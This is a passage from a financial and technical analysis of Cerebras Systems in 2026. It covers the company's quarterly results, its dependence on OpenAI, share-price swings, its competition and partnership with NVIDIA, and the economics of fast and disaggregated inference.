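The $16.3 million is what remains after the other three figures. Subtracting it is reasonable because Cerebras earns almost nothing on costs it passes on. Adding back the warrants is harder to defend. Under GAAP, shares given to a customer count as a discount on the price, and OpenAI's warrant is largely a discount. Core revenue shows sales before that discount, so it measures how much customers are buying but overstates what shareholders receive for it. The adjustment will also stay large, because at the end of June Cerebras still had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet to deduct from future revenue, up from $152 million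 at the end of 2025.

Cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of the GAAP revenue, 265 percent more than a year earlier, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the machines and services, was 20 percent. Analysts had expected 35.7 percent, according to *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经. Adding back the warrants gives a core margin of about 34 percent, down from 47 percent in the first quarter and 41 percent in the second. Cerebras pays for buildings, staff and equipment before a site earns its full fees, so expanding fast lowers the margin even if each site later becomes profitable.

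After operating expenses of $266.2 million, Cerebras had an operating loss of roughly $224 million. Share-based pay accounted for $155.1 million of the operating loss and the warrants for $36.4 million. Without them, the loss would have been about $32 million. The net loss of 67 cents a share implies a total of about $150 million. This is smaller than the operating loss, probably because Cerebras earns interest on the billions it raised in the IPO.

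Cerebras forecast fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, above the $271.2 million analysts had expected. That would be 34 to 43 percent more than in the previous quarter, but less than OpenAI alone would owe for a full quarter of its first 250 megawatts.

### A share price that moves with OpenAI

The shares began trading on 14 May, and the company's market value rose to nearly $95 billion (杨, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, Wallstreetcn). If that figure includes all options and warrants, it equals about $300 a share. By 18 June the price had fallen 31 percent from its high (Kansal, 2026, *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*).

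Cerebras's first two sets of results after the listing disappointed investors. In June the shares fell 10 percent because a shortage of data-centre space was squeezing margins (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). In August they fell nearly 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*.

The shares fell another 20 percent around the start of October, to their lowest price since the listing, after OpenAI chose NVIDIA's GPUs for a new Ultrafast mode. Investors feared that OpenAI was moving its fastest services away from Cerebras. Sam Altman then called Cerebras a "close partner" in a public post, and the shares rose by more than 10 percent on the next trading day. Analysts at Citi left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged, as 杨 reports. They argued that AI labs tend to launch their newest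 models on chips they already have in-house and move them to outside services like Cerebras later. The contract partly supports Citi's forecasts, since OpenAI owes the fees for delivered capacity whichever models it runs there. But OpenAI's choice of chips affects whether it will want the optional 1.25 gigawatts, and investors who value Cerebras at many times its annual revenue are counting on growth beyond the first 750 megawatts.

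The shares closed at $97.75 on 12 November, just before the third-quarter results. They rose 17 percent on those results and a new agreement with Microsoft, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. At the end of November the price was back to about $100, some 46 percent below the IPO price, as Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reported. On 1 December Cerebras announced a partnership with NVIDIA, and the shares jumped about 26 percent (BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026)), to around $126. Four days later Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that one customer relationship was moving the shares more than any partnership announced that month.

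### If OpenAI spends less

The worry in December 2026 was about OpenAI's finances. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it relies on investors to pay many of its bills.

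Payments to Cerebras are a fairly small part of those bills. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would owe between $5 billion and $6.7 billion a year, or 10 to 13 percent of its current revenue, and it would not reach that level before the end of 2028. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, selling 1.5 percent of the company would cover the whole $20 billion. OpenAI therefore looks unlikely to fail outright to pay in the next year or two, but much of the backlog falls due after 2029, and its finances are hard to predict that far ahead.

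A partial retreat is more plausible. OpenAI can decline to buy the optional capacity, worth about $33 billion at the current price per megawatt, and can let each tranche expire at the end of its first term. If a data centre is late, OpenAI would probably wait a few more months if it had plenty of money, but it could use its right to cancel if it needed to save. Delays are therefore a greater risk to Cerebras when OpenAI is short of money.

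New customers could limit the damage. AWS has made the firmest known commitment. Under a term sheet signed in March 2026, it will install Cerebras machines in its own data centres, starting with a binding multi-year lease for a minimum amount of capacity. The two companies had signed the definitive agreement by the June earnings call, according to MarketBeat. AWS also gets a warrant for 2.7 million shares at $100 each, which vests mainly if it buys far more than the first lease covers. At a share price of $126, the whole warrant would be worth about $70 million, so it gives AWS a much weaker incentive to expand its purchases than OpenAI gets from its nearly free shares. Cerebras expects its service on Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models, to start in the first quarter of 2027.

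Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told CNBC that revenue from Microsoft could begin in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras also has an agreement with Oracle. All three companies run large clouds and could resell access to Cerebras's fast chips to thousands of businesses, which would spread its revenue more widely than one more large buyer could. But a cloud company can offer a chip to its customers without promising to buy much of it, and only firm commitments enter the backlog. Without OpenAI, the June backlog would have been about $5 billion, while the data-centre leases run for as long as ten years.

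## What the deal shows about competition with NVIDIA

Cerebras's chances of replacing OpenAI's money with other customers' depend on whether inference is becoming a separate hardware market, in which specialised chips can take business from NVIDIA's GPUs. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) quotes Andrew Feldman telling The Wall Street Journal that NVIDIA did not want to lose OpenAI's fast-inference business, and "we took that from them". He expects fast inference to grow from a niche into most of the market, as instant results did in web search.

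NVIDIA argues for flexibility. Harris writes that operators can move programmable GPUs between training, inference and reinforcement learning as demand changes, so they don't have to buy spare capacity for each job. That is a fair point against the Cerebras contract, under which OpenAI pays for fast capacity even when few customers want it. Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, said in April 2026 that the market for standalone Cerebras machines would shrink considerably if NVIDIA offered comparable speed within CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use.

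### A small part of OpenAI's supply

In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 10 gigawatts of chips that it is designing with Broadcom. Cerebras's 750 megawatts would be about 3 percent of the total. These plans are looser than the Cerebras contract, and the NVIDIA plan began as a letter of intent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a more specific plan to use 3 gigawatts of NVIDIA capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training. Cerebras's order is a quarter the size of that inference capacity.

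OpenAI is still adding GPUs. In November, TensorWave, a cloud company that runs only AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years under the AMD partnership (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). The first capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave therefore expects to deliver three-fifths as much power as Cerebras in about a third of the time.

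The gap in revenue is much wider. NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, according to Xinhua, about 550 times the $210.8 million that Cerebras earned in its third quarter. NVIDIA's revenue also grew faster, doubling in a year while Cerebras's rose by about 55 percent. Even with all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI's fees to Cerebras would equal 1 to 1.5 percent of NVIDIA's current revenue.

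These ratios don't isolate the market Feldman is talking about. NVIDIA's revenue includes chips for training and for slower inference. NVIDIA also records most of its revenue when it delivers the hardware, while Cerebras spreads the income from a rented machine over several years. A megawatt of GPUs and a megawatt of wafers also produce different numbers of tokens at different speeds. But the figures show that OpenAI has not moved away from NVIDIA. Cerebras has taken, at most, the fastest part of OpenAI's inference.

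### Speed for each user against total output

Whether fast inference becomes a large market depends on how much the extra speed costs. GPUs lower the cost per user by processing many users' requests in a batch, but memory limits the size of the batch because each conversation needs its own key-value cache.

In a typical model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The model fits on one B200 or two CS-3s:

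| | One B200 | Two CS-3s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 180 GB | 88 GB |
| Memory left after the weights | 110 GB | 18 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 33 | 5 |
| Power, including the server | 1.8 kW | 46 kW |

The GPU reads all 180 gigabytes of weights and caches to write one token for each of its 33 users. At 8 terabytes a second it can do this 44 times a second, so it produces at most about 1,470 tokens a second, or 815 per kilowatt. The two CS-3s would need about 37,500 tokens a second to match that output per kilowatt, or 7,500 for each of their five users. Cerebras quotes about 4,400 tokens a second per user on the newer CS-4, but for gpt-oss-120B, a model that reads far fewer weights per token.

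With only one user, the GPU produces at most 109 tokens a second, and the wafers need to produce only 2,800 tokens a second to match its output per kilowatt. He and colleagues found the wafer more energy-efficient because they compared single-user speeds, but an operator with many users can get more from GPUs. Real GPUs don't reach these maximum speeds, so the wafer's actual disadvantage is probably smaller.

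Output per megawatt matters more when power is scarce. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that inference demand will grow 24-fold from 2026 to 2030, while data-centre capacity will grow only 2.2-fold. Meeting all that demand would take about 11 times as many tokens per megawatt.

### Which work repays the premium

Operators can accept lower output if customers pay enough for speed. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives these prices for a million tokens written by GPT-6.2 Astra:

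| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Background work, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 |

At six times the Standard price, OpenAI can give up five-sixths of a machine's output without losing revenue. At three times the price, it can give up two-thirds.

For customers, the premium is worth paying when someone whose time is expensive is waiting for the output. Suppose a coding agent generates 100,000 tokens to finish a task. On the older GPT-6 Astra, those tokens cost $5 on Standard and $30 on Ultrafast. If Standard generates 50 tokens a second, the output takes 33 minutes, or 4 minutes at eight times the speed. The customer pays $25 more to save 29 minutes, which makes sense if the engineer costs more than about $50 an hour and has nothing else to do in the meantime. An engineer who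 runs five agents at once and checks them in turn gains much less. Even Er, writing for Cerebras, recommends Standard for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

Voice assistants benefit because callers spend less time waiting while the model thinks. Standard is already fast enough for the spoken answer itself, since people speak at only three or four tokens a second. But if the model first writes 500 tokens of hidden reasoning, the caller waits about 9 seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard speed and less than a second at its Ultrafast speed. OpenAI also recommends Ultrafast for diagnosing outages and checking suspicious transactions, where a late answer is much less useful.

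Faster inference has almost no benefit for a job like labelling a million documents overnight. It is also a poor fit for tasks with long prompts and short answers, because OpenAI raises the prices of input and output tokens by the same multiple.

The premium for fast inference may not last. Cerebras's managers told analysts in June that fast inference sells at high prices because demand exceeds supply, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). NVIDIA now supplies fast inference too, and new suppliers would push prices down.

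### NVIDIA's fast inference

In December 2025, the same month OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras, NVIDIA made a $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips also keep a model's weights in SRAM. The price was about four weeks of NVIDIA's current profit. Burke describes the deal as both an acquisition and a licence, but formally it was a licence. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that NVIDIA paid for the right to use Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. This gave NVIDIA much of what a buyer would want without buying the company.

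The timing fits Feldman's account of a company worried about losing fast inference, but it doesn't prove that Cerebras caused the deal, since OpenAI and Cerebras didn't announce their own agreement until January.

The resulting product, Groq 3 LPX, had entered full production by 24 August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). A rack holds up to 256 chips and works beside NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs, which process the prompt while the Groq chips generate the response. CBINEWS reported that in a test by Artificial Analysis, Groq 3 LPX generated 3,400 tokens a second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context, four times as fast as competing platforms. In June, Converge Digest had reported that Artificial Analysis's tests put Cerebras well ahead on the same model. CBINEWS doesn't name the competing platforms, but if Cerebras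 was among them, it lost its lead on that model within about two months.

Larger models should suit Cerebras better. Burke calculates that a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2,000 Groq chips (eight racks) but only 23 Cerebras wafers, so data moves between chips much less often in the Cerebras system. That count is based on only half a byte per parameter and leaves almost no room for key-value caches, so a real service would need more wafers.

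NVIDIA also competes with its ordinary GPUs, which run GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. Harris attributes that service's speed partly to OpenAI's own models, which helped optimise the inference software. 杨, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI also chose NVIDIA GPUs for the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, a successor to the model that Cerebras launched in August. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* recommends Ultrafast on both models for interactive applications and coding, the kind of work OpenAI bought its Cerebras capacity for.

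Feldman's claim was therefore more accurate in spring than in autumn. Cerebras powered the first Ultrafast service in August, but NVIDIA GPUs were running the same tier for newer models less than two months later. NVIDIA hasn't published speeds in tokens per second for these models, so Cerebras's wafers may still be faster. But OpenAI evidently finds GPUs fast enough for a service it sells at its highest prices.

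### Splitting a request between two machines

Cerebras has meanwhile started to use GPUs itself. In disaggregated inference, prefill runs on one kind of machine and decode on another:

1. A scheduling program sends the prompt to a GPU with free capacity.
2. The GPU reads the whole prompt and stores its results in a key-value cache.
3. Software copies the cache over the network into the memory of a Cerebras system.
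4. The Cerebras system writes the answer one token at a time and adds each new token to the cache.

The network is slow compared with the wafer's memory, but the prompt's cache crosses it only once per request. At the CS-3's 150 gigabytes a second, the 3.3-gigabyte cache from the earlier example takes about 22 milliseconds to transfer, in which time Sol Ultrafast could write 16 tokens. The 33-gigabyte cache from a 100,000-token prompt takes only a fifth of a second, but it fills three-quarters of a wafer's memory, so long conversations remain expensive to serve even after the split.

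Cerebras put its first version into production in November 2026, using AMD's Instinct GPUs for prefill and CS-3s for decode. AMD had invested in Cerebras in February. Talpade reports that on 14 November the combination produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3s alone, without slowing the answers. Cerebras measured this over a few hours on its public gpt-oss-120B service.

A fivefold gain means that prefill must have taken up at least 80 percent of the wafers' capacity before the change, unless the wafers also began handling decode more efficiently. If prefill had taken only 20 percent, removing it would have raised output by at most a quarter, so a service with short prompts and long answers would gain much less than fivefold. The test also compares Cerebras with its own earlier setup, so it doesn't show whether the combination produces more tokens per megawatt than GPUs alone.

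The gain could still matter a great deal to OpenAI because it is buying a fixed number of megawatts. If the contract lets Cerebras install mixed systems, the same 750 megawatts could serve several times as many fast answers. Cerebras plans to use the design across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, in its own cloud and its partners' data centres.

For AWS, Amazon's Trainium3 chip will replace the AMD GPUs. Cerebras expects the same fivefold gain when the service opens on Amazon Bedrock in early 2027. Partners can use all of Cerebras's software, or connect only the parts for decode and cache transfer to their own scheduler and prefill system. This makes Cerebras machines easier to sell, because a cloud company can add them to the chips it already owns instead of replacing those chips.

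### NVIDIA as partner and rival

On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration on the same design. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs, process the prompts, and CS-3s generate the answers. NVIDIA's open-source Dynamo software schedules the work, and Cerebras's KVPortal moves the cache between the machines (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). NVIDIA says that installation has begun in customers' data centres and that the combined system will reach Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. In 2027 the companies plan to add NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring the use of NVLink Fusion, which connects other companies' chips to NVIDIA's.

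The deal makes NVIDIA and Cerebras partners in the whole system, but they still compete in decode. Barron's wrote that it had turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally, as Inquisitr reports, but NVIDIA also sells Groq 3 LPX for the decode job it has now given to the CS-3. An operator that buys Vera Rubin GPUs in 2027 will be able to put either company's decode machines beside them.

NVIDIA gives up little in this arrangement. It sells GPUs for prefill whichever decode machine the customer picks, and customers can switch those GPUs to other work when demand for fast answers drops. Cerebras gets a much-needed way into data centres that already run on NVIDIA hardware. In a Futurum survey that Burke cites, 85.1 percent of buyers named NVIDIA as a preferred supplier of AI chips and 11.9 percent named Cerebras. Cerebras's work with AMD and AWS also gives it alternatives if NVIDIA starts to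 favour LPX.

The collaboration partly supports the claim that inference is a separate market. NVIDIA now accepts that a specialised chip can be worth adding to its GPUs for decode, and it has paid $20 billion for such a chip of its own. But it describes the joint system as serving the "premium range" of the market, a much narrower role than Feldman expects. There is also little evidence yet that such chips reduce NVIDIA's sales, since each joint installation includes NVIDIA racks. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that the companies had published no benchmarks, power figures or customer names, so outsiders can't yet compare the joint system with NVIDIA's own.

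Both companies also depend on TSMC. Cerebras's chips avoid the most contested parts of TSMC's production because they use neither the 3-nanometre process nor CoWoS, the packaging that joins a GPU to its stacked memory. But Burke points out that Cerebras relies on a single 5-nanometre process, and that TSMC is converting some of that capacity to 3 nanometres to supply NVIDIA. OpenAI's entire order needs about 32,600 wafers over three years, while TSMC ships more than ten million a year, so TSMC can easily fill the order but has little reason to keep an older production line open for a customer of that size. Cerebras will eventually have to move to a newer process, where it would compete with NVIDIA for capacity.
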